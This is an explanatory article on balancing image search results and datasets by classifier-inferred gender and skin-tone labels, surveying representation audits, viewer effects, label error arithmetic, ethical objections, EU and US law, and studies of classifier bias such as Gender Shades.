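# Balancing image selections with inferred gender and skin-tone labels, and how classifier errors carry into the result

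## Unbalanced image results and the idea of balancing them by classifier

Image search engines, stock photo libraries and people who build image datasets all choose a small selected set of images from a very large collection. Software usually gives each image a relevance score, a number for how well it fits the query, and keeps the images that score highest. Mehrotra and Celis (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, describe the task as picking, from m items that each have a value, the n items whose values add up to the most, where n is far smaller than m. This rule doesn't consider who is in the images, and for queries about people, the selected set often shows a narrower range of people than the world contains.

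A common remedy is to balance the results with a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort images into groups. The classifier guesses the gender or skin tone of each person in the collection, and the selection includes a fixed number of images from each guessed group. Some guesses are wrong, and these errors carry into the selection.

### Who appears in image results

Most later work starts from *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015). In July 2013, Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of 96 occupations. They paid three workers per image on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to record whether it showed women, men or both. Many occupations were unusable. "Dishwasher" mostly returned pictures of machines. "Hairdresser" returned pictures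 of hairdressers with their clients, so it was unclear which person a label described. For "firefighter", a majority of workers agreed on only 64% of the images, largely because most of the images showed dark silhouettes. That left 45 occupations to compare with employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The best-known result is for chief executives. *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a summary from the researchers' own university, the University of Washington, reports that women made up 11% of the people in the image results for "CEO" but 27% of actual US CEOs. Some accounts give these figures as 10% and 28%. The gap was wider for authors, with women making up 25% of those pictured and 56% of those in the job. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% of those pictured, although men and women do that job in equal numbers.

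These are the extreme cases; in nearly half of the occupations, the two shares were within five percentage points of each other. Kay and colleagues estimated that image results for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men would show about 45% women (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). They also saw signs that the results exaggerate whichever gender already has the majority, but the statistical support was weaker (p = 0.06). Both tendencies lower the share of women shown for male-dominated jobs, but they roughly cancel for female-dominated jobs.

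Gender counts also miss how people are portrayed. When Kay and colleagues asked people to rate the images, they rated pictures of the less common gender as less professional and more inappropriate. Many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were models in costume. A search engine that simply moved more of those pictures to the top would show a more balanced gender ratio, but its results would arguably be worse.

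Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, repeated the exercise in December 2019 with the same 96 occupations and the top 100 results for each. Their Occupations dataset has since become a test collection for balancing methods. About 620 Mechanical Turk workers in the US labelled the main person in each image, and the majority of three answers again decided each label. This time they judged skin tone as well as gender, using the six-step Fitzpatrick scale for skin tone. Agreement between workers was moderate (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About 35% of the images were labelled "male" and 26% "female". The rest had no usable gender label, for example because the picture was a cartoon, the person's features were hidden or there were several main figures.

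For skin tone, 52% of the images fell in the three lighter types and 10% in the three darker ones. Combining skin tone with gender gives 27% fair-skinned men, 21% fair-skinned women, 6% dark-skinned men and 3% dark-skinned women. The rest lacked at least one label.

Celis and Keswani prefer to measure the share of anti-stereotypical images, which show a person of the less common gender in the occupation searched for, such as a woman in a job that mostly men do. That share was about 30%, up from a little over 20% in the 2013 results, while the overall share of women had risen from 37% to 45%. In 35 of the 96 occupations, none of the top 100 results showed a dark-skinned person of the less common gender.

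A share of 30% does not by itself prove that the search engine distorts anything. The less common gender is by definition less than half of the workforce, and in some jobs far less, so the figure measures how far the results are from equal shares, not from the labour market. The 35 occupations with no image of the less common gender are harder to explain by the makeup of the workforce, although a small group might not appear among a hundred results when about forty of them have no usable label.

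Other audits from before and after that re-collection had mixed results. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found that men were still overrepresented for a majority of the jobs examined, and that women appeared lower on the page for many of them. Mother Jones' *It's True* (October 2025) described the results for many professions as a wall of stock photos that suggests gender parity.

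The newest audit, *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026), searched Google Images for 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries in August 2023. On average, women made up 29.2% of the people in the images for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers, while they hold 26.7% of parliamentary seats worldwide. Compared with each chamber's actual membership, the results showed too few women for 20 chambers and too many for 21, with no significant difference for the rest. In a second round in March 2024, which covered 11 countries and 152,098 images, the corresponding shares were 22.5% and 27.0%. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) reports comparable findings for candidates in the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Women were about 39% of the people in the images, a bias the paper calls "rather small".

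Whether image results count as unbalanced depends largely on what they are compared with. Women still make up less than half of the people shown in political searches, but on average their share is about the same as their actual share of parliament members.

Balancing only the number of women and men in image results can also leave a skew in their ages. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. The women in them were consistently younger than the men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work.

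### Effects on viewers

Kay and colleagues asked people what share of workers in an occupation were women, then two weeks later showed them a page of image results with a manipulated gender mix and asked again. People's first estimates were quite accurate, and they mostly stuck to them. The manipulated page accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, so going from an all-male page to an all-female one would move an estimate by roughly seven percentage points.

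Rohrbach and colleagues found a much larger effect. They showed 607 people in the US and UK a mock Google page for their country's lower house, with either equal numbers of women and men or one woman to nine men. Those who saw the skewed page underestimated women's real share of seats by 10.9 points on average, while those who saw the balanced page were almost exactly right. In a further experiment with 781 Americans, estimates of nonwhite politicians' share dropped by a similar amount when the page showed few of them.

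That is about a quarter of the change in what people saw (from 50% women to 10%), compared with 7% for occupations. It is unclear why the two differ so much, though people may hold firmer views about nurses and engineers than about the make-up of a legislature. Both experiments measured beliefs right after exposure, and the page with one woman for every nine men was more lopsided than the average the same team found on Google. The resulting effect on how electable people considered women was small, at 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to +5.

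In two other experiments, participants did the searching themselves. Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias* summarises one in which 450 people looked up occupations in either Google News or Google Images. Those who searched for images were more likely to report gender-biased associations. In the other, with 459 participants, Guilbeault and colleagues found that people who had picked an image of a woman for an occupation estimated the average age of its workers to be 5.46 years lower than did people who had picked an image of a man.

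Kay and colleagues also asked people to rate the quality of pages of images. The raters scored pages higher when they matched the stereotype, with more men for male-dominated jobs and more women for female-dominated ones. Balancing a page may therefore make it look worse to users, at least at first.

### Classify, set a target, select

In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Guilbeault says that there are more images of men than women online, but ample images of both for every occupation he and his colleagues studied. If so, the problem is which images are ranked highest, and it looks fixable because there are enough images to fill a balanced page.

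The obstacle is that a picture on the web seldom comes with a record of the gender or skin tone of the person in it. Hiring people to supply one is possible for a study and hopeless for a search engine. Celis and Keswani needed close to 30,000 individual judgements for fewer than 10,000 images, and about two fifths of the images still ended up without a gender label. Mehrotra and Celis say flatly that for images on the internet, labelling them all "is not viable". Hence the practice, which has three steps:

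1. Classify. Run a pre-trained classifier over the collection and store its guess for each image. The guess is an inferred label, as opposed to one that a person gave.
2. Set a target, the group shares to aim at. Kay and colleagues sketched the options without choosing between them: leave the stereotype in place, match the real workforce, or go for equal shares.
3. Select. Take the images with the highest relevance scores, subject to a balance constraint, a rule for how many images of each group the selected set must or may contain. For a page of 20 with equal shares, that means the ten highest-scoring images with the label "woman" and the ten highest-scoring with the label "man".

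When the third step treats every inferred label as correct, the procedure is fixed-label selection.

Balancing by classifier appeals to engineers because nobody has to look at the images, and the part of the system that computes relevance can stay as it is. Researchers had already developed methods for selecting items under balance constraints. These methods need a group label for every item, which a classifier supplies at almost no cost. Kay and colleagues wrote in 2015 that automated gender classification would soon match or beat human annotators.

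Auditors use the same tools. A later University of Washington team used both volunteers and gender detection software. Rohrbach and colleagues used Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, to sort more than 1.3 million depicted people into men and women, too many to sort by hand. When they checked 300 cases themselves, their labels closely matched the software's (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

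That is reassuring for an audit, which needs only approximately correct totals, so a man labeled as a woman can offset a woman labeled as a man. Errors do not cancel as easily in a selection, because each label helps decide which pictures appear on the page.

### Errors in a collection of 100 images

Suppose a collection holds 100 images, of which viewers would say 20 show women and 80 show men. A classifier labels nine in ten images correctly in each group.

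| | Label "woman" | Label "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of women | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Images of men | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

People usually ask how many of the women a classifier recognised, which the rows of the table show. Someone who selects by label needs the columns. Of the 26 images labelled "woman", 18 (69%) show women. This is the label precision, the share of images with a given label that truly belong to that group. The other 31% is the false discovery rate.

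The second number is the leakage rate, which statisticians call the false omission rate. It is the share of images the classifier did not label "woman" that show women. Here that is two of 74 images, or 2.7%.

The classifier is right nine times in ten, yet nearly a third of the images it labels "woman" show men, because the collection has four times as many men as women. A 10% error rate among the men produces eight wrong "woman" labels, against only 18 right ones from the women. If the collection had 50 women and 50 men, the same classifier's precision for "woman" would rise to 90%, and the leakage rate would rise to 10%. Both numbers therefore depend on the collection as well as the classifier, and the scarcer group, which balancing is supposed to help, tends to get the less reliable label. Real classifiers also make more mistakes on some groups than on others, which complicates matters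 further.

Suppose a page shows 20 images from this collection, ten from each label, and the classifier's errors are spread evenly over the relevance scores. The ten images labeled "women" will include about seven women, and the ten labeled "men" will include 0.3 women on average. A viewer would therefore see about seven women and 13 men, even though the labels are balanced. This is still better than the result without balancing, which would be about four women if relevance had nothing to do with gender.

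Balancing images by inferred labels may not improve the result. Mehrotra and Celis describe a case in which the highest-scoring items already represent two groups in proportion, but the labels are noisier for one group than for the other. Forcing the labels into proportion then makes the true shares disproportionate, creating a disparity that was not there before. On the Occupations dataset, a selection that relied on a gender classifier reached only 36% anti-stereotypical images, compared with Google's 30%. For any collection without human labels, the question is therefore whether a set balanced by inferred labels is actually balanced and, if not, how large the imbalance is and which groups it disadvantages.

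## What the labels stand for and when they may be inferred

Judging whether a classifier mislabeled an image requires knowing the right label. This is difficult for a picture of a stranger, because the label "woman" can refer to three different things.

Gender identity is how a person understands their own gender, and only that person can report it. Perceived gender is what viewers judge from the face, hair, clothes and setting. A classifier's output is one of two categories, "male" or "female", which the program learned from pictures that other people had labelled, usually by looking at them. The three usually agree, but if viewers take a woman for a man and the classifier labels her "male", the label matches her perceived gender and not her gender identity.

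Researchers who balance images have mostly labelled how people are perceived. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) tried to repair the pictures of people in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images. They asked crowd workers for perceived gender, since identity may not show in a photograph, and offered the answers "Male", "Female" and "Unsure". "Unsure" was meant both for unclear pictures and for people with diverse gender expression. Workers chose it for 16.5% of the images of scuba divers, who wear masks, and for 58.2% of the images of births, which show newborn babies. Because "Unsure" mixes the two, it can't be balanced as a third gender, and Yang and colleagues left it out when they worked out which categories they could balance.

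They also reviewed the attributes that US anti-discrimination law protects, such as religion, national origin, disability and race, and concluded that a picture can show only colour, gender and age.

### Skin tone, race and the two scales

Skin tone is visible, whereas race and ethnicity are social categories that depend on ancestry, country and how people describe themselves. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) steer image generators towards a chosen mix of people. They measure only skin tone in the results because race is "not reliably inferable from appearance alone".

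In practice, researchers often conflate skin tone and race. Yang and colleagues use skin colour as a stand-in for race. Celis and Keswani compare the share of dark-skinned people in their image results with the share of Black workers in US labour statistics. This is understandable, since labour statistics are broken down by race and not by skin tone, but it means comparing skin-tone labels with a target for race. Nizam and Davis faced the same mismatch, so they calculate a distance from the target only when the user has set it in skin tones. When the target comes from race statistics, they report only the direction in which skin tones moved.

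Most of this research uses the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. It runs from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which is deeply pigmented and hardly ever burns. The first version had four types, all for white skin, and the types for brown and black skin came later. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google published in 2022, has ten steps based on how skin looks and covers darker tones in more detail. Nizam and Davis measured their images on both scales and found consistent results.

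Neither scale comes with a way of placing a photograph on it. People do it by eye. Software often computes the individual typology angle, a measure from skin science:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Here $L^*$ is the lightness of a patch of skin, from 0 to 100, and $b^*$ is how yellow it is. A larger angle means lighter skin, and fixed thresholds divide the angles into six groups. But the lightness of a patch in a web photo also depends on the lighting. Skin with $L^*$ = 65 and $b^*$ = 18 has an angle of about 40 degrees, which falls in the "intermediate" group. If slightly dimmer light lowers the same person's $L^*$ to 58, the angle drops to 24 degrees, which falls in the "tan" group.

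Few projects balance on all six or ten steps of a skin-tone scale. Celis and Keswani merge types I to III into "fair" and IV to VI into "dark". Yang and colleagues merge the six groups of the typology angle into light, medium and dark. Nizam and Davis also use three groups for their main results, with types I and II as light and type III as medium. A person with type III skin is therefore fair in Celis and Keswani but medium in Nizam and Davis, so percentages from the two are not comparable.

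Merging skin types also hides which types were selected within each group. If half of a page has to show "dark" skin, twenty images of people with type IV skin meet the rule just as twenty of people with type VI would, so a selection that favours lighter skin within each group will go unnoticed.

There is still a good reason to merge the six skin-tone steps into "fair" and "dark", because doing so gives more images a usable label. In the Occupations dataset, a majority of labellers chose the same lighter type for about 34% of the images and the same darker type for about 6%. After the merge, 52% counted as fair and 10% as dark. The extra 22%, over a third of all the images with a usable skin-tone label, must be images whose labellers agreed on the half of the scale but not on the step. Labellers can still disagree at the border, where a difference of one step now changes the label from "fair"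 to "dark".

### How far people agree

If the label stands for what viewers perceive, the natural standard of truth is what viewers say. They don't all say the same thing. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, compares the share of images on which two labellers agree, $p_o$, with the share on which they would agree by luck, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Celis and Keswani report a mean kappa of 0.58 and a median of 0.62 across all pairs of crowd workers who had more than five images in common. If chance alone would produce agreement on half of the images, a kappa of 0.58 means that two workers agreed on 79% of them.

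A simplified calculation roughly shows how this affects the final labels. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each worker independently departs from the prevailing view on 12% of the images. Two workers then agree about 79% of the time, and the majority of three, which is the rule Celis and Keswani used, differs from the prevailing view on about 4% of the images. That 4% is probably too high for gender, because the published kappa combines gender with skin tone, which is harder to judge. It is too low for dark or blurred pictures, where workers tend to make the same errors. When a classifier disagrees with 4% of such labels, some of the disagreements may therefore be errors in the labels.

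Yang and colleagues handled disagreement differently, by asking new workers about an image until at least two, and at least half of those asked, agreed on a category. Two workers were enough for 70.8% of the images and four for 97.3%. The first figure is more informative, because the procedure added workers until enough of them agreed. For almost three images in ten, the first two workers did not settle the gender, skin colour and age of the people shown. The researchers also threw out every answer from workers who did badly on test images, whose correct answers the researchers had decided themselves.

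The labels can still be useful, but "true gender" or "true skin tone" in this literature nearly always means the majority opinion of a few paid viewers. For Occupations, the viewers all lived in the United States, and viewers elsewhere might draw the line between fair and dark skin differently.

### Objections to labelling people by appearance

Some researchers think that nobody should make these labels, however well people agree on them. Much of the discussion goes back to *How Computers See Gender* (2019), in which Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker examined commercial services that guess gender from faces. Celis and Keswani cite its findings that the services perform badly on transgender people and cannot return a non-binary gender. Better training data might help with the first problem but can't help with the second, because a program with only two possible answers is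 wrong about every non-binary person.

In *Learning to Diversify from Human Judgments*, Denton, Beutel and colleagues at Google (2020) extend the objection to human labellers. They argue that mistakes are always common when outsiders infer a personally held identity, and that its nuance and context may also be lost. For gender, they write, labelling by crowd workers or algorithms can be "an act of violence in and of itself". They propose asking people of many backgrounds which images they feel represented by, so that nobody assigns a category to the person in the picture. They concede that a system built this way still has to encode visual markers of social categories. That seems unavoidable, because a method can't diversify by gender without responding to signs of gender. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether anyone should record the category next to a stranger's photograph, and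 who gets to see it.

Yang and colleagues labelled the gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 images, but decided not to publish the labels. A wrong label can harm a model trained on it and can also distress the person in the photo, and the researchers could not rule out such errors even with careful checks. They proposed a web interface instead. A user picks a target, such as equal numbers of women and men among the programmers, and the interface returns a set of images with some of the larger group removed.

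Even this can reveal labels, because a user could compare the set before and after and work out how the missing people had been labelled. The interface therefore always withholds 10% of the smallest group too, and it refuses requests for a single category or for groups with fewer than ten images. Under these rules, Yang and colleagues could balance 131 of 139 categories by gender and 117 by skin colour. However, the rules also prevent outside researchers from using the labels to measure how often a model fails on each group, which is one of the main reasons for having them.

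### The case for balancing what viewers see

Celis and Keswani defend the use of perceived attributes because stereotypes work through appearance. A page of chief executives who all look male has the same effect on viewers whatever the executives' gender identities. They therefore consider the true labels often irrelevant as well as unknown. The experiments with manipulated result pages support this view, since the participants who changed their estimates could judge the people pictured only by their appearance.

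This is a good argument when a search engine aims to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, and it settles which attribute to balance for that purpose. It does not address the worry about storing labels, and it does not apply to every other purpose. For example, a stock library that wants to know whether transgender models get a fair share of the work learns little from perceived gender. Unlike a search engine, though, the library can ask the models how they identify.

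### Vendors that withdrew gender labels

Two of the three largest cloud companies have sided with the objectors, at least on gender. In February 2020 Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would label people "person" instead of "man" or "woman". It said that appearance does not reveal a person's gender and cited its own principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its Azure face service's estimates of gender, age, emotion, hair and makeup, among other attributes. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year. Microsoft's main concern was that people could misuse these estimates, exposing others to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services.

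Amazon's Rekognition service, which Rohrbach and colleagues used to count politicians, still returns "male" or "female". Amazon warns in its documentation that the prediction describes how a face looks in one image, not the person's gender identity.

The withdrawals also took the labels away from people who wanted them for balancing, though they can still use Amazon's service or freely available models that no company can recall. Although Google had withdrawn its labels, it said when it published the Monk skin-tone scale two years later that it would use the scale in its own products, including image search.

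### European law

The answer in law depends on the attribute, and skin tone is the awkward one.

| Rule | Gender | Skin tone | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on biometric categorisation | Outside | Outside | Inside, with an exception for labelling or filtering datasets |
| AI Act: high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Outside, on the Commission's draft reading | Unsettled | Inside |
| EU data protection law: sensitive data | Outside | Inside if it reveals racial or ethnic origin | Inside |
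| Illinois biometric privacy law | Label outside, face scan possibly inside | Same | Same |

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, religion or philosophy of life, sexual orientation or sex life, political views, or membership of a trade union. Gender is not on the list. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* add that the ban would not cover a system that categorises people by skin or eye colour, but would cover one that claims to deduce race from a voice.

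The ban also has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including images. The Commission explains that such labelling may help ensure the data "equally represent all demographic groups". This closely matches the purpose of balancing by classifier, so a dataset builder could probably infer even race without breaking the ban. A search engine that filters its results for every query is a little further from the Commission's examples, which concern training data, medical images and police work. Images scraped from the web may not have been lawfully acquired, in which case the exception would not apply.

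A gender classifier is not exempt from these rules just because it identifies no one. The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, "such as facial images". This wording is unchanged in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EU data protection law's narrower definition covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which would include most of the studies in this field, but data protection law still applies to them.

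The AI Act's "high-risk" class, one level below the banned uses, includes biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes. It carries duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) links those attributes to the list of sensitive data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this means that assigning an age or gender to a customer from facial features is outside the high-risk rules. The guidelines are still a draft, and the duties for this class start on 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

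The GDPR's list of sensitive data, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 4a*, includes racial or ethnic origin but not gender or skin tone. A gender label attached to an identifiable person is still ordinary personal data, so whoever stores it needs a legal basis. Skin tone is a harder case because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. A team that records skin tone as a surrogate for race, as Yang and colleagues openly did, would have trouble arguing in Europe that the labels don't reveal race.

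If the labels do count as sensitive data, the July amendment to the AI Act may still allow their use. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems, where the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities urged in January 2026 that such use remain limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final text includes that condition.

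The other conditions fit a one-time audit much better than a running search engine. The user must show that no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, which seems to rule out publishing a dataset with the labels attached. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, but a search engine that balances every new page never finishes correcting it. Methods that diversify images without labelling them also make it harder to argue that the labels are strictly necessary. It is not obvious that a lopsided page of stock photos harms anyone's fundamental rights in the article's sense, and the article creates no duty to look for bias.

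### US biometric privacy law

The United States has no federal counterpart. The most important state law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, because it lets individuals sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was deliberate. Companies must inform people and obtain their written release before collecting a "scan of hand or face geometry". The act exempts photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as hair or eye colour. A gender or skin-tone label itself therefore looks safe, but companies risk violating the act when their software measures the face to infer that label.

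In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photos annotated with facial measurements, skin colour, age and gender, to help developers make face analysis work equally well for everyone. Illinois residents who appeared in the photos sued, and in 2020 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

In a later case, against Meta, a federal appeals court decided in 2024 that the Illinois law does not cover a numerical summary of a face if the summary cannot identify anyone. Under that reading, a program that computes a gender score and keeps no reusable face template has a fair defence, although Illinois courts can interpret the law differently. Texas and Washington also regulate biometric identifiers, but only their attorneys general can enforce those laws.

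## How gender and skin-tone classifiers err

Software labels a picture in stages. A detector draws a box around each face or person, and the software crops each box and resizes it to a fixed number of pixels. A neural network turns those pixels into a score, say 0.8 for "woman", and a threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a label. A published accuracy figure usually covers only the last two stages, scoring and thresholding.

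### From image to label

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, ran the whole sequence on a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Their detector looked for whole people. In a check of 200 images, it drew the right boxes in 82.5%, missed at least one person in 7.5%, and boxed something that was not a person in the other 10%.

Detectors that need a face miss far more images of people. Girrbach and colleagues found people in more than twice as many images as an earlier project that searched the same collection for faces. If the two counts are comparable, a face classifier can't label over half of the images that show someone, and a selection rule that requires a label can never pick them. The people in those images have turned away, stand too far off, or wear a mask or visor, so the losses are probably heavier for welders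 and surgeons than for estate agents.

The team also discarded small figures. To set the minimum size, it shrank 1,286 human-labelled cut-outs step by step. Below 30 pixels on the shorter side, even the better of two models agreed with the human labels less than 90% of the time. Discarding everything under that size removed more than a quarter of the 277 million boxes.

The margin around the box also affects the result, because a tight crop cuts away hair and clothing and a loose one may include a second person. Girrbach and colleagues therefore gave their classifier four possible labels: "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". Most gender classifiers have only the first two, so they assign one of them even to a blurred shoulder.

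Applying a threshold turns the classifier's score into a label and discards the score, so an image at 0.51 gets the same label as one at 0.99. Raising the threshold for "woman" makes that label more precise but also causes more women to be labelled as men.

### Asking a vision-language model

A newer option is a model that handles both images and text. CLIP, the best known of the earlier models, converts an image and a sentence into lists of numbers that it can compare. It can classify gender by comparing a picture with "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and choosing the closer match. Later models answer questions in words. Girrbach and colleagues gave three small ones a multiple-choice question and told them to choose a gender only if there were visual cues for it.

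The team then trained a faster classifier on 100,000 cut-outs, nearly all of which had been given the same label by all three models. It scored 97.2% on held-out images from that pool, but the pool excludes most of the images on which the models disagreed, which are presumably harder to classify. On two datasets with human labels, it scored 95% and 90%. The team attributes the 90% to labeling errors in that dataset, because every model they tried disagreed with 10% to 13% of its labels and many of those labels looked wrong on inspection. That is plausible, although models trained on similar web images can also make the same mistakes.

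The highest recent accuracy figures for gender come from generated faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three labellers on such images, where the intended gender is known. CLIP was right more than 99% of the time, as was FairFace, a free classifier trained on 108,501 faces with a fairly even racial mix. DeepFace, another free package, was right 93% of the time.

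Race is harder to classify, and accuracy depends heavily on how the question is posed. CLIP answered correctly about 95% of the time when that test offered it four racial groups. *D3G* (Hickmon, 2025) offered it seven groups for photographs of people at work, and CLIP matched the reference label for only 26% to 45% of the photographs, depending on the wording. The reference labels were FairFace guesses, so some mismatches may be FairFace's errors. Still, the dataset's creator had counted 91% of the people as White, so a program that always answered "White" would probably have done better than CLIP.

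A newer kind of model is not necessarily a better labeller. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested six diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks throughout it instead of writing from left to right. Accuracy fell to nearly zero for some racial groups, and gender errors were skewed in opposite directions in different model families. Switching models could therefore reverse which gender is undercounted.

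### Gender Shades

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) showed for three commercial services in *Gender Shades*. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for their good balance of women and men and wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's Fitzpatrick skin type, and the gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance. In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through the three services, which came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

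| Share given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Error rates for darker-skinned women were much the same, at 24% to 36%, when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits separately. They did this because the European portraits tended to be sharper, so picture quality might have explained the errors. The South African portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included people of both skin groups.

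The top row gets most of the attention, but anyone who selects by label needs the second row as well. Face++ and IBM did equally badly on darker-skinned women. Suppose a collection shows 100 darker-skinned people, 20 of them women. At IBM's error rates, about 23 would get the label "woman", and only 13 of those labels (58%) would be right. At Face++'s rates, there would be about 14 such labels, and 13 (96%) would be right. Both services would leave seven women among the "men". (In the paper's own results, the rows for "positive predictive value", a term that normally means label precision, hold the share of each group labelled correctly.)

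### Measurements since 2018

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the audited vendors updated their systems and substantially narrowed the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, most of them from IBM's research division, retested the IBM service in August 2018 on a close copy of the parliamentary set (*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, 2018). It misclassified 17.5% of darker-skinned women, half the earlier rate, and at most 1.5% of each of the other three groups.

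Since Microsoft and Google have withdrawn their gender labels, people who want to balance a collection now often use free models. One of these, FairFace, does well on clean portraits. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) measured its gender accuracy at 97% on a standard set of real faces. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues ran three free tools, FairFace, DeepFace and InsightFace, on 26,400 generated faces. The tools mislabelled women far more often than men, especially when the prompt included a negative word such as "unhappy" or "untrustworthy". The study treated the gender given in the prompt as correct, so some of the errors may come from the image generator, which might have drawn a face that people would not take for a woman's either.

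In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) tested how much the training images affect a gender classifier. They trained the same small network separately on UTKFace, an older web collection; on FairFace; and on BalancedFace, a new set they built to balance 189 combinations of age, race and gender.

| Share given the right gender | Trained on UTKFace | Trained on FairFace | Trained on BalancedFace |
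|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| White men | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| East Asian women | 88.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| East Asian men | 70.1% | 68.2% | 74.1% |

All three classifiers are weak because the researchers trained only a small final part of the network. They also split each dataset into its own training and test images, so the columns may differ partly because the test faces differ.

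With those reservations, the first network errs towards "man" for Black faces and towards "woman" for East Asian ones, a pattern that the usual summary, "worse for Black women", leaves out. Balanced training data mostly removed that tendency but did not make the network better at telling Black women from Black men, since the average of the two rates was 74% before and 73% after. In a collection with equal numbers of Black women and men, the precision of the label "woman" would drop from 88% to 73%, because the network finds more of the women but also mislabels many more men. The third network may therefore be preferable for a demographic audit that aims for equal treatment, while the first may suit someone who needs a reliable stock of images of Black women.

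Age makes a difference of similar size. The FairFace-trained network correctly labelled 84% of women in their twenties but only 58% of women in their sixties, while for men the rate rose from 69% to 88%. BalancedFace raised the rate for women in their sixties only to 63%. The women in images labelled "woman" will therefore tend to be younger than the women in the whole collection, which adds to the age skew that Guilbeault and colleagues found online.

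### Competing explanations

The most common explanation is that the training data contain too few darker-skinned women. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) trained five networks on the fairly balanced FairFace dataset, and all five were still least accurate for Black women. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classified the gender of 80% of Black women and 94% of White men. When it was trained on UTKFace, where only 41% of the people were women and several racial groups were missing, those figures were 58% and 91% on the same test images.

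Skewed data thus seem to widen a gap that exists even without them. The skew may explain less of the widening than Krishnan and colleagues suggest, because their UTKFace training set was also less than an eighth the size of the other.

Skin tone itself is an unlikely cause of the gender errors. Muthukumar and colleagues lightened or darkened only the skin in the parliamentary portraits and ran the IBM service again. Lightening corrected the label for only five of 212 darker-skinned women, or nine with a more realistic method. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced at most two new errors. Most of the darker-skinned women whom the service labeled as men had extreme scores that barely changed, and a different threshold would not have corrected their labels either.

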